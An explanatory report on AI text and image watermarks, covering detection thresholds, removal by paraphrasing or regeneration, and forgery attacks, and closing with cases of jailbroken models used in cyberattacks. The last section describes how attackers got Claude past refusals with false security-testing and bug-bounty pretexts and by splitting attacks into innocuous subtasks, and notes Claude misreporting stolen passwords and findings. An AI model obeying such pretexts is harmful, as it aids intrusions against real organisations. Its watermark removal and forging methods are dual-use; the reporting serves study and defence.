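The most detailed recent figures concern textGrain, the watermark that OpenAI announced on 5 October 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages. At that setting, it found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. For 400-token passages, the figure was about 95% in some tests, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI To Add Invisible Watermarks To Text Generated By ChatGPT And Codex* (2026). The detector did much worse on subjects such as mathematics, where the model often has little choice about what to write next.

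Light editing makes the watermark much harder to detect. In another test on 400-token passages, the detector identified about 92% of the unedited ones. After OpenAI replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, it identified 66%, according to Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU*. When 25% of the words were changed, it identified 17%.

The green and red method helps explain such a steep fall. Replacing one word affects two results, because the new word may have a different colour and the next word is now checked against a different split. If someone replaces a quarter of the words at random, only about 56% of words (0.75 × 0.75) are both unchanged and still follow the same word as before. In the earlier example, the 30 extra green words drop to about 17 and z falls from 4.2 to 2.4, a score that about one in 120 unmarked texts would reach. textGrain may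 differ in its details, but any method that ties each choice to the words before it will lose a larger share of its signal than the share of words replaced.

Asking another model to rephrase the whole text is easier than editing it by hand and damages the watermark more. In the study by Milis and colleagues, rephrasing removed one well-known watermark from about nine in ten texts. A 2024 editorial in *Nature* had warned that it was "still comparatively easy for a determined individual" to remove a text watermark.

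Goedecke thinks this will always be true. Pictures contain a lot of fine detail that nobody notices, whereas he argues that readers can see any change to a sentence. That goes a little too far, because a reader who never saw the alternative won't notice that the model wrote "grey" instead of "overcast". But the provider has far fewer places to hide a pattern in text than in a picture, and anyone who rewrites the sentence changes all of them. A text watermark is mostly useful for catching people who paste in an answer unchanged.

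The 1% setting is also too loose for accusing anyone. A university that used it on 10,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about 100 students. A stricter threshold would wrongly flag fewer students but miss more watermarked essays. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". At first, only approved researchers and expert organisations can use its detector.

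### Hiding a pattern in a picture

Developers can add an image watermark to a finished picture or build it into the process that generates one.

In one kind of built-in watermark, the provider puts a pattern, for example a set of rings, in the random noise that many image generators refine into a picture. The pattern influences the whole composition, so there is no unmarked original for the watermark to degrade. To check a picture, the detector runs the generation process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the pattern there. Developers can also retrain the generator so that its pictures carry a mark, as Meta did with Stable Signature.

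The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* favors built-in watermarks on the grounds that marks added afterwards are more vulnerable to cropping, rotation and similar changes. It lists SynthID as built-in, but *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's own description of the system, explains that Google adds the mark after generation for practical reasons.

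Google has many image models and keeps replacing them. If each had its own built-in watermark, Google would have to run many detectors on every picture. A mark added after the picture is generated works with any model, and Google can update it or switch it off without changing the model. Detection also has to take little computation because Google expects to check pictures far more often than it makes them, and running a generator backwards to find a mark is slow. Adding the mark afterwards slightly reduces image quality and causes a short delay after each picture.

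SynthID-Image consists of an encoder and a decoder, two neural networks that Google trained together. The decoder learns to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones even after somebody has edited them. In simplified form, training looks for the encoder *f* and decoder *g* that minimise

E[ error(g(t(f(x))), marked) + error(g(t(x)), unmarked) ], with d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here *x* is a picture, *t* is a random edit such as a crop, and E is the average over many pictures and edits. The condition on the right limits the visible difference *d* between the original and the marked copy to a small amount, ε. A larger ε would allow a stronger mark, but people might see it.

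To check that viewers couldn't see the watermark, Gowal and colleagues relied more on human judges than on automatic quality scores. For each method they compared, they collected 5,000 ratings of marked pictures and 5,000 of unmarked ones. The judges saw only one version of a picture, much as an ordinary viewer would, and looked for flaws. SynthID added fewer visible flaws than any other method tested. Logos, greyscale photographs and other pictures with large plain areas are the hardest to mark invisibly, and Gowal and colleagues suggest leaving nearly uniform images unmarked.

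The mark can also carry a hidden number, for example to show which company's generator made the picture. A detector can misread this number even when it finds the mark reliably. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, holds 136 bits. After random edits, the decoder read 99.59% of the bits correctly. If the mistakes were spread evenly, it would get all 136 right in only about 57% of pictures (0.9959^136). The real share is probably higher because mistakes tend to cluster in badly damaged pictures, and a provider can add spare bits to correct some mistakes.

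Google has published this general design and the results for SynthID-O, but it keeps the networks it uses for its own pictures private, so outsiders can't repeat its tests on the version most people encounter.

### What the threshold decides

The image decoder also produces a score, and someone has to choose how high it must be before the detector reports a watermark. A lower threshold catches more damaged watermarks but wrongly flags more unmarked pictures.

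Even a very low error rate produces many mistakes when a detector checks enough files. If it wrongly flags one unmarked photograph in 100,000, checking a billion of them produces 10,000 false reports. Tom's Guide's *Google just launched a free AI detector for music, videos, and images* reports about a million SynthID checks a day. If 800,000 of the files checked had no watermark, the same error rate would produce eight false reports a day. A rate of 0.1%, which Gowal and colleagues used to compare watermarks, would produce 800. The public detector may not operate at either rate.

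How far to trust a positive result also depends on how many of the files have a watermark. Suppose 100 photographs in an archive of a million are marked, and the detector finds them all. If its false positive rate is 0.001%, it also flags about ten unmarked photographs, so 91% of its reports are right. If the rate is 0.1%, it flags about 1,000 unmarked photographs, and only 9% of its reports are right.

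Gowal and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold by experiment. They set aside *n* unmarked pictures, and for each new picture calculate

p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures with at least as high a score) / (n + 1)

A small *p* means that few unmarked pictures look as much like marked ones as the tested picture does. If the detector reports a watermark only when *p* is at most 0.001, it should wrongly flag at most 0.1% of unmarked pictures. With n example pictures, the smallest possible *p* is 1/(n + 1), so a false positive rate of one in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 examples.

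They make the same comparison with a set of marked pictures, and the detector can leave the result undecided when the two comparisons are inconclusive. SynthID had a similar middle result when it launched in 2023. Popular Science's *Google made an invisible watermark for AI-generated images* describes three levels of confidence, the middle one a warning that the picture might contain a watermark. The public site now gives a yes or no.

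The promised error rate holds only if the pictures people check resemble the examples. A new phone camera or editing program could change photographs in ways the examples don't cover, and the rate could rise until somebody noticed and updated the examples. Looking for a specific watermark produces fewer false positives than guessing from a picture's appearance, but no threshold rules them out, although Engadget's *How to use Google's SynthID AI detection website* suggests that the method should eliminate them. Google updated its detector in October 2026 after Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that it had flagged five apparently real photographs.

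### Ordinary edits to pictures

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O and seven other watermarks on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 kinds of edit that people can easily make on a phone or computer, including rotations, filters and added text. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found SynthID-O in 99.98% of pictures when the strength of the edits varied at random. The next best watermark was detected in 90.62%.

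The table shows the results for SynthID-O and two of the other methods, with every edit at its strongest setting. Watermark Anything comes from Meta, and StegaStamp is an older academic method.

| Type of edit | SynthID-O | Watermark Anything | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100.0% | 84.0% | 99.8% |
| Noise | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Added text or logos | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
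| Image quality, such as compression | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Shape and position, such as cropping and rotation | 100.0% | 76.0% | about 16% |
| Several edits combined | 98.1% | 56.0% | about 27% |
| All types | 99.7% | 83.4% | about 67% |

Every method's watermark survived added text and logos. The methods differed more on cropping and rotation, which move the pattern away from where the decoder reads it. StegaStamp performed poorly on these edits even though it left the most visible flaws in the image, so a stronger mark isn't enough if the decoder can't handle the change.

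Google ran this comparison and chose the edits, and it had developed SynthID with this kind of edit in mind. It tested the other methods at their developers' default settings. The gap might be narrower if someone else had chosen the edits, but it is large enough that SynthID-O is probably well ahead on everyday edits.

Journalists have reached a similar conclusion about the version in public use, as in Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026). A French report on that article, *Le filigrane SynthID de Google est difficile à contourner*, describes the watermark as particularly resistant to editing and compression. It adds that this resistance doesn't solve misinformation, partly because different platforms' systems don't work together.

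### Deliberate removal

The 99.98% figure is an average over ordinary edits, but an attacker can choose whatever works best, such as having another AI model redraw the picture. The new version may look almost the same, but the second model regenerates the fine detail, so much of the watermark may be lost. Gowal and colleagues made sure that SynthID could withstand some weak, freely available models of this kind, but they don't give a success rate for stronger ones. They consider perfect security impossible and try to make removal too expensive on a large scale.

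In its launch post, Google DeepMind (2023) conceded that SynthID "isn't foolproof against extreme image manipulations". Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, was more sceptical. "There are few or no watermarks that have proven robust over time," he said in MIT Technology Review's *Google DeepMind has launched a watermarking tool for AI generated images* (2023).

Early tests supported him. In a removal contest at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, the winning team reported removing 95.7% of the watermarks with very little damage to the pictures. In 2025, researchers at the University of Waterloo presented UnMarker, a removal tool that needs no access to the detector and no knowledge of how the watermark works. The university's announcement, *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, claimed that the tool could remove any AI image watermark, but reported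 that it worked more than half the time on several systems, including SynthID. That rate would still be enough for a propagandist who has many pictures and needs only some of them to pass.

In April 2026 a software developer claimed to have worked out how SynthID marks pictures. Google replied that it was wrong to say the developer's tool could systematically remove the watermark. Punto Informatico's *Il watermark AI di Google è stato violato?* reports that the developer partly agreed, admitting to confusing the detector without erasing the mark. Whether that difference matters to someone checking a picture depends on how the detector reports an uncertain result. A warning would at least make people suspicious, but a plain "not detected" would let the picture pass.

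None of this gives a reliable removal rate for the SynthID of late 2026. Google's test covers ordinary edits to the partner version, UnMarker dates from 2025, and the developer's claim fell short of removal. The best reading of the evidence is that casual editing rarely defeats SynthID on images, while a skilled attacker has a fair chance. (There is also a mathematical argument that no strong watermark can survive every attack, but it depends on assumptions about what the attacker can do.)

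Watermarks are also harder to repair than safeguards. A company can update a chatbot for everyone at once, but Google can't strengthen the mark in a picture that people have already downloaded. It can only improve the detector, which has to keep recognising every old version of the mark. If someone finds a reliable way to remove one version, pictures with that version may stay vulnerable for as long as they circulate.

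### Who uses SynthID and how to check for it

In October 2025, Gowal and colleagues counted over ten billion images and video frames marked with SynthID. A year later, the total was over 180 billion images and videos, plus more than 240,000 years of audio, according to Xataka's *Google abre SynthID para comprobar si una imagen, vídeo o audio es*.

Nvidia adopted it too in 2025, and OpenAI, the South Korean internet company Kakao and the voice generator ElevenLabs followed in 2026, as Sims reports in *Google is making AI images easier to create*. Apple has joined as well, though when Google's public site opened in October, it couldn't yet recognise Apple's marks. Meta uses a separate watermark, Content Seal, with its own detector, which sometimes missed Meta's own pictures, according to a Reuters report cited by Engadget.

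Users must log in to Google's public site with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account. Search Engine Journal reports that a positive result for Google's mark reads "made or edited with Google AI". This covers both retouched photographs and invented scenes. The site recommends uploading the best available copy, since each compression may weaken the mark. People can also check files in Gemini, Google Search and the Chrome browser, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*.

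The site limits how many files each person can check. Engadget puts the limit at around ten a day and Xataka at 20. A Google spokesperson told Ars Technica that the limit is meant to stop people from using the results to work out how to remove the watermark. If an attack needed 10,000 checks, one account with ten a day would take almost three years. A thousand accounts could finish in one day, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well Google can spot accounts that work together.

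These checks matter more now that the visible mark on Google's pictures is optional. Bonk (2026) reports in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* that users have been able to remove it since August 2026, while the invisible SynthID mark stays. Someone who finds such a picture on social media will see no sign of its origin unless the platform labels it or they check it themselves.

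## How can content that no AI made come to carry an AI watermark?

People can copy an AI watermark onto other content because a detector can check only whether the hidden pattern is present, not who put it there. Researchers have copied watermarks by learning them from large collections of marked texts and pictures, and have copied one from a single picture. In the best-documented test on a commercial product, Amazon's detector accepted the forged watermark in 399 of 400 pictures, though Amazon has since changed the system.

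An attacker can sometimes make a real photograph look AI-generated without copying a watermark. If they make a small edit to the photograph with an AI tool, the tool may add a genuine watermark.

### An edit can change the meaning and leave the mark

Providers want a watermark to survive editing, since otherwise anyone could remove it by changing a few words. But most text detectors don't check meaning, so they can't distinguish a harmless correction from a malicious edit.

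*Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a watermarked sentence, "K.G. is widely acknowledged as good". Changing the last word to "bad" reverses the meaning. Every other word still follows the same words as before, so the detector still counts it as green or red as it did before the change. In a longer example, a few edits turn a watermarked text praising an award winner into an attack on her, but the share of green words falls only from 95% to 85%.

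Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, did the same with a short watermarked biography of Alan Turing. They changed the years of his birth and death, made him American and credited him with work in musicology. The text's z-score was 5.98 both before and after the changes, well above the usual detection threshold of 4. They then had another language model alter a few words in each of many watermarked texts. About 94% of the altered texts were still detected as watermarked. Of the 100 that the researchers read, 92 were fluent and either wrong or opposite in meaning to the original.

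They also inserted offensive words at random places to see how many they could add before the watermark became undetectable. For all three watermarking methods they tested, the median limit was more than 20% of the text's length, or over 40 words in a 200-word text. The z-score formula explains why the limit is so high. If a 200-word text has 142 green words, 42 more than expected by chance, its z is 42/√50, or about 5.9. If someone adds 40 words, about half of them will be green by chance, so they don't change the excess. But each added word spoils the check on the word after it, which reduces the excess to about 33.6. The text now has 240 words, so z is 33.6/√60, or about 4.3, and the detector still reports a watermark.

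When someone maliciously edits a watermarked text, the model still wrote most of it, so the detector is right that AI was involved. But the provider may be blamed for a statement its model never generated. Pang and colleagues consider this trade-off fundamental, because a watermark that disappeared after one malicious edit would also disappear after one honest correction. They advise against using a robust watermark on its own as proof that content is authentic.

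The same probably applies to pictures. In Google's tests, the SynthID watermark survived all the text and logos that testers added to marked pictures, so it would presumably survive a false caption too.

Robustness also helps people forge watermarks on unmarked content, because a detector that recognises damaged watermarks has to accept imperfect copies too. In *WMCopier*, Dong, Shuai and colleagues (2025) give the example of a picture watermark that carries a hidden 40-bit number. An unmarked picture matches about 20 of the bits by chance. To wrongly flag fewer than 5% of unmarked pictures, the detector needs to require only 26 matching bits. To keep that rate below 0.1%, it would need to require 31, so a forger could still get nine bits wrong.

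### Learning a text watermark from many examples

In the green and red method, the same key always produces the same split after the same word, so green words follow that word more often in marked text than in ordinary text. Someone who collects enough marked text can estimate which words are green without knowing the key, and then make their own language model favour those words.

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev automated this in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024). Collecting the marked text would have cost less than $50 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024. They could then forge any number of texts, and the detector accepted more than 80% of them as watermarked. They mainly targeted a version of the method that other researchers had thought safe, in which the colours depend on several words. Pang and colleagues later repeated the attack with 2.2 million tokens of marked text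 and succeeded 91% of the time, though watermarking with three keys instead of one cut this to 13%.

An attacker can also train a second model on the watermarked answers, which then learns to produce the watermark itself. In a small experiment, *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) trained a copy on watermarked answers from a Llama 2 chat model that refused every harmful request in the test. The copy gave harmful answers to 71% of the requests. Half of these answers scored at least as high on the watermark test as the top 0.2% of unmarked texts. A detector set to flag 1% of unmarked texts would have attributed more than half of the harmful answers to the original model.

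Developers can make a pattern harder to learn by making each split depend on more of the preceding words, since each combination is then rarer, but this also makes the watermark easier to damage. Replacing a quarter of the words at random leaves about 56% of the checks intact if each split depends on one preceding word (0.75²), but only about 32% if it depends on three (0.75⁴).

Developers can't simply choose between the risks of forgery and removal, because Jovanović and colleagues found that what they learned for forgery also helped with removal. On its own, a popular paraphrasing program almost never removed their main target's watermark from long texts, but it succeeded more than 80% of the time when guided by the learned pattern.

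These attacks depend heavily on how much text the attacker collects. In *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately used a smaller collection of 10,000 marked texts and a detector set to flag 1% of unmarked texts. The standard green and red detector flagged only 6% to 19% of forgeries made with Jovanović's method as watermarked, compared with 36% to 48% of those made with their improved method.

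They also tried to forge Google's text watermark, SynthID-Text, apparently with much less success. In one test, genuine marked texts scored 0.584 on average, while the forgeries scored only 0.505, close to the score of about 0.5 for unmarked text. Elsewhere in the study, texts with an average score of 0.506 set off the detector only 8% of the time, so few of these forgeries can have passed. The test used a small open model, and a forger with more text might do better. Still, the 80% figure from 2024 is a poor guide to the text watermarks companies use now, since Jovanović and colleagues knew of no company that used one at the time.

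### Learning a picture watermark from many examples

Many image watermarks add a similar faint pattern to every image. The oldest way to copy the pattern is to average many marked images, which blurs their contents together and leaves the pattern visible. The copy is rough, and the method works badly when the pattern depends on the image.

Dong and colleagues trained an image generator on 5,000 watermarked pictures. A generator learns to reproduce what its training pictures have in common, including a watermark that people can't see. When their generator then slightly altered an ordinary photograph, it added the watermark too. The researchers didn't need to know how the watermark worked, and they used the detector only to test the results.

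The first tests covered four published watermarks, including Meta's Stable Signature. On average, 97.4% of the forgeries passed a detector that wrongly flags 5% of pictures with no watermark. That detector is lenient, but the forgeries had 94.6% of the hidden bits right, so most would probably have passed a stricter one.

The researchers then tested Amazon's Titan image generator, which had a public detector. They used Titan to make the 5,000 pictures they needed, which they estimated cost about $200. They then forged its watermark on 400 other pictures, 100 from each of four collections. The detector accepted all but one as watermarked, usually at its highest confidence level. With the averaging method, it accepted 28% to 42%, always at a lower confidence level.

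The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), given in decibels, is the usual measure of how well a forged picture preserves the original. The forged Amazon pictures had a PSNR of about 32 dB, meaning a pixel typically differed from the original by 2.5% of the full brightness range. The averaging method's pictures had a PSNR of 24 dB, a typical difference of 6.3%. Dong and colleagues treat any picture above 30 dB as indistinguishable from the original to the eye. That threshold is only a rule of thumb, because the same change is easier to see in a clear sky than in grass.

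The researchers reported the problem, and Amazon updated its system on 28 March 2025, so the figure of 399 out of 400 describes the old version. Amazon said the update made detection more robust and kept its accuracy, but did not say how many forgeries would still pass.

### Copying the mark from one picture

Dong and colleagues' method failed against Tree-Ring, a watermark that developers build into a generator's starting noise. The detector accepted 3% to 6% of the forgeries as watermarked, about the same as the 5% of unwatermarked pictures it accepts at that setting. Researchers call this kind of watermark semantic because it affects the objects in the picture and their arrangement instead of adding a faint pattern on top.

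Semantic watermarks are vulnerable in a different way because their detectors rely on an estimate of the picture's starting noise. In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024) found that an attacker can make a similar estimate with an unrelated generator, even one with a different design. They used this in two attacks, each of which needs only one marked picture. The first makes small changes to a real photograph until its estimated noise resembles that of the marked picture. The second reuses the marked picture's noise to generate a picture of something else.

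Copying a watermark matters most when the watermark also identifies the user. In the Bochum team's example, a user called Alice generates a picture of a diving cat and posts it online. An attacker copies its watermark onto a photograph of the moon landing, and the service that generated the cat picture then reports that Alice generated the photograph too. Anyone who has shared a single picture from such a service could be framed this way.

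*Reject and Report* (November 2026) repeated both attacks on a newer semantic watermark called PRC. Without any added defence, the detector accepted 99.0% of the real photographs the researchers had marked. It also accepted 95.6% of the new pictures generated with one version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and 75.1% of those generated with an older version.

According to *SemBind* (2026), such attacks assume that the attacker knows which watermarking method the provider uses and how it is set up, but not the key. A provider could keep the method secret, but security researchers generally assume that such secrets get out. The attacker must also use a substitute for the provider's generator. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) reports that the mismatch between the two generators limits the forgery's quality and leaves traces that can reveal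 it.

No company was known to use a semantic watermark when Dong and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025, so the Bochum results are more a warning about a proposed replacement than about the watermarks people encounter today.

*Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2025) describes another attack that needs only one marked picture. It targets ordinary watermarks, which a provider adds to a finished picture. The researchers, mostly from Meta, used no real watermarks in training their model, which learned to tell clean photographs from ones with artificial flaws such as faint waves and lines. The model could then estimate which faint details of a marked picture didn't belong there, and the researchers added those details to other pictures.

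They tested four watermarks on 100 pictures each and measured the share of hidden bits that the decoder read correctly from the forgeries. Guessing would give 50%. The forgeries reached 100% for CIN, 83% for MBRS, 83% for Meta's own Video Seal and 61% for TrustMark. These aren't detection rates, but the MBRS result would pass almost any reasonable detection threshold, because 83% of its 256 bits is about 212, more than ten standard deviations above the 128 expected by chance. Whether a detector would accept TrustMark's 61% depends on the detector's threshold and the number of bits in the watermark.

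The difference seems to come from how much the decoder depends on the picture itself. Video Seal adapts its pattern to each picture, which defeats averaging, but its decoder depends little on whether the pattern suits the picture. TrustMark's encoder and decoder both seem to depend strongly on the picture, so a pattern taken from another picture fits badly.

| Attack | Marked pictures needed | Watermark | Result | PSNR |
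|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 5,000 | Four published watermarks | 97.4% accepted | 32.9 dB |
| Dong and colleagues | 5,000 | Amazon Titan, before the March 2025 update | 399 of 400 accepted | about 32 dB |
| Dong and colleagues | 5,000 | Tree-Ring | 3–6% accepted, no better than chance | about 33 dB |
| Müller and colleagues, repeated in *Reject and Report* | 1 | PRC | 75.1–99.0% accepted | – |
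| Souček and colleagues | 1 | CIN, MBRS, Video Seal, TrustMark | 100%, 83%, 83% and 61% of bits correct | 31.3 dB |

The quality figures in the table are averages, and Souček and colleagues admit that their method can blur fine natural texture such as the surface of water. They also point out that someone could make a generated picture look real by copying onto it one of the invisible watermarks that some press agencies and camera makers have tested or adopted for authentic photographs.

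### Following a detector's answers

Pang and colleagues also forged text watermarks without collecting any marked text. They had a small language model propose possible next words and used the detector's confidence scores to choose between them. The resulting texts passed as watermarked 98% of the time for two watermarking methods and 85% for a third. The watermarks' robustness helped here too, because the detector doesn't need every word to carry the mark.

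The attack took about three queries per token, or nearly 600 for a text of 200 tokens. It also needed a score that changes a little with each word. A yes-or-no answer usually stays the same when one word changes, so the attacker learns very little from it. This fits the results of Milis and colleagues. It suggests that a provider can open a text detector to the public at fairly low risk of forgery if it withholds the scores.

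A public detector also lets attackers check whether a forgery passes, whatever method they used to make it. Dong and colleagues chose Amazon for their test because Amazon let people use its detector and Google didn't. Google has since opened its own, but under the site's reported daily limits, one account would need 20 to 40 days to check 400 forgeries. Those limits would slow down a researcher but would hardly stop a propagandist who needs one convincing picture.

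### Has anyone forged SynthID?

A software developer who goes by Aloshdenny claimed in April 2026 to have worked out how SynthID marks pictures. Weatherbed (2026), in the Verge article *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, reports that the developer claimed to be able to strip the watermark and also insert it into other pictures. The work reportedly required only 200 pictures from Gemini and no access to Google's software. The pictures were plain black or white, so almost anything else visible in them after amplification would be the watermark.

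Google denied that the tool could reliably remove SynthID, but its statement to The Verge didn't mention adding it. Weatherbed, who hadn't tried the tool, concluded that SynthID didn't seem so broken that unskilled people could download something to add or remove it. Punto Informatico notes that a real break would have let anyone make genuine content look AI-generated.

The idea behind the claim is reasonable. Souček and colleagues tested a similar approach, taking each watermark from a plain grey picture and adding it to other pictures. The decoder then read 100% of the bits correctly for CIN, 83% for Video Seal, 80% for MBRS and 54% for TrustMark. The approach therefore copied some watermarks almost completely and others hardly at all, and these results don't show how well it would work on SynthID. If Google had followed Gowal and colleagues' advice to leave nearly uniform pictures unmarked,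 the developer would have had no watermarked plain pictures to use.

Independent tests have addressed other questions, such as whether a watermark can be removed. *MarkNull* (2026) tried to remove SynthID from 20 pictures made with Google's Imagen 3. The watermark withstood one simple attack but failed badly against more advanced ones. The researchers used the Gemini chatbot to check whether the mark was still there, and Gemini doesn't always report SynthID results consistently. In any case, removing a watermark is easier than adding one, because the attacker only has to damage the pattern, not reproduce it.

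*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) used OpenAI's SynthID checker on pictures from the social network X. It found the watermark in none of the pictures that weren't AI-made, and in 36 of the 200 made by OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Most of the other 164 apparently lacked it because they were made before OpenAI introduced the watermark or were missed when it was introduced. The watermark first appeared in pictures posted on 25 April 2026. These results are good evidence that false positives are not frequent, but the test did not include deliberate attempts to cause them.

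Nobody seems to have published an independent test of whether people can add SynthID to pictures that Google's models didn't make. The developer's claim is weak evidence that they can. A better reason to take the possibility seriously is that forgeries have succeeded against Amazon's system and several published watermarks. Such a test would be fairly easy to run now that Google's detector is public.

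### How Amazon's own tool gave its watermark away

A watermarking method can be sound and still fail because of how a company builds it into a product. Amazon's Titan generator could edit pictures that customers uploaded, for example by removing an object. Titan added its watermark to the entire picture, however small the edit. Customers could therefore isolate the watermark by comparing the edited picture with the original, because the watermark was the only difference outside the edited area.

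A watermark can be copied from an AI-edited image onto a real photograph, as Wickens and Schulz (2024) of the security company HiddenLayer showed in *Attack on AWS Bedrock's 'Titan'*. They used Titan to remove a man from a real photograph of the Eiffel Tower, worked out the watermark from the result and added it to the original photograph. The picture looked unchanged, and Amazon's detector reported a watermark with high confidence.

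Moving the mark to a different picture was harder, because Titan's pattern followed the edges of the objects in the original picture and only worked on others with very similar edges or hardly any. This doesn't stop someone who wants to discredit a particular photograph, because they can upload that photograph and get a watermark made to fit it.

Wickens and Schulz also found that the detector usually recognised a piece of a watermarked picture only 32 by 32 pixels in size. Amazon presumably wanted the watermark to survive cropping, but this also let an attacker leave out the part that Titan had changed and still have more than enough of the watermark for the detector to recognise.

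On 13 September 2024, Amazon changed Titan so that it marks only the areas it has modified. Customers could no longer get a clean copy of the watermark by comparing two versions of the same background. The change did not stop attacks that learn from pictures Titan generates from scratch, which carry the mark all over. Amazon had to update its system again about six months later because of Dong and colleagues' work.

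### A genuine mark on a real photograph

The simplest way to put an AI watermark on a real photograph is to edit it with an AI tool, as in the reversal attack that Young and colleagues describe. An attacker might start with a real photograph of a politician accepting an envelope, use an AI tool to tidy a corner of the background, then spread the edited copy and invite people to check it for a watermark.

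Nothing in the file is forged, so better keys and stronger watermarks wouldn't help. The short answer people get when they check misleads them. Google words its site's positive result to cover edited pictures as well as generated ones, but many people will take it to mean that the scene never happened.

Marking only the edited area, as Amazon now does, doesn't necessarily solve this. If the detector still recognises very small pieces of the watermark, it may flag a whole photograph because of one retouched corner. Viewers would need to know where in the picture the watermark is, not just whether there is one.

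The attack is limited in practice because an unmarked original exists. If a news agency has already published the photograph, anyone can compare the two copies and see that they differ only in the corner. The attack works best when few people have seen the picture, or when the edited copy spreads first and the photographer is unwilling or afraid to come forward with the original.

People can also add an AI watermark to their own pictures by accident. A witness who photographs a crime may add one by using an AI tool to brighten the picture or remove a passer-by. A defence lawyer could then use the watermark to cast doubt on the evidence, without having to forge anything.

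## What harm have jailbreaks and fictitious watermarks done outside tests?

Jailbroken models have helped criminals, and apparently state-backed spies, break into computer networks. The recorded harm from fictitious watermarks is much smaller, mostly confusion about particular pictures and videos. There is no publicly known case of a forged invisible watermark deceiving the public. No one has a reliable count of either kind of harm.

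### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins and attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and warning the organisations affected.

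The attackers got past Claude's refusals by falsely claiming to work for legitimate security firms and telling Claude it was helping to test defences. Their software also divided each attack into small technical jobs that looked ordinary on their own, so Claude never received the whole plan. LayerX's researchers later used much the same story to get Claude to attack a network.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness, testing it and getting in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude also reported stolen passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

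Nearly all of this account comes from Anthropic, and only its own monitoring detected the activity. Check Point Research (2026), part of a security company, notes that independent researchers disputed the disclosure because it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same attacker. The broad story is probably true, since a company gains little by inventing a crime committed with its own product. The 80% to 90% figure is less certain, because it depends on what Anthropic counted as work and outsiders can't check it.

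### The Mexican government breaches

There is much better evidence for a later case. In February 2026 the Israeli start-up Gambit Security reported that a hacker had used Claude to break into Mexican government networks, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Gambit had found long conversations between the hacker and Claude in publicly accessible material. Anthropic investigated, confirmed that the hacker had jailbroken Claude, and banned the accounts.

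The conversations show how the hacker jailbroke Claude. The hacker claimed to be working on a bug bounty. When the instructions included deleting logs, Claude objected that honest testers need to document what they do. The hacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed plan, which it followed. Claude ran thousands of commands on government networks, though it still refused some requests.

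Gambit's first report put the theft at 150 gigabytes, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the total presumably includes companies, duplicates or people who have died. In February, Gambit didn't know what the hacker had done with the data, if anything.

Several other details are in dispute:

- **The victims.** Live Science reports that the campaign hit nine agencies by mid-February. Mexico's electoral institute, which Gambit had named as a victim, said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco also denied a breach.
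- **OpenAI's part.** Gambit said the hacker turned to ChatGPT for advice on moving through the networks. OpenAI said its tools had refused the hacker's attempts to break its rules. Some requests may have looked harmless enough to get an answer.
- **The attackers.** Check Point describes a single operator, and Live Science a small group.

Gambit published its findings on the day it launched publicly with $61 million in funding, so it had a reason to make them sound dramatic. But a second company, Dragos, has examined part of the evidence. Its *AI in the Breach* analyses over 350 files from the intrusion at a water utility serving Monterrey, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. It found that the attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion and build tools, and OpenAI's models for analysis.

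It is harder to establish how much of the harm the jailbreak caused. The researchers found evidence that the attack exploited at least 20 vulnerabilities, and a skilled team might have exploited them without a chatbot. The jailbreak seems to have let one person or a few people do the work of such a team.

### The jailbreak that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a few trusted organisations. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the US, including Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

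The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had told the government about a jailbreak, which it described as little more than asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would block nearly every new model from the leading companies. UK AISI has jailbroken every system it has tested, which supports the second point.

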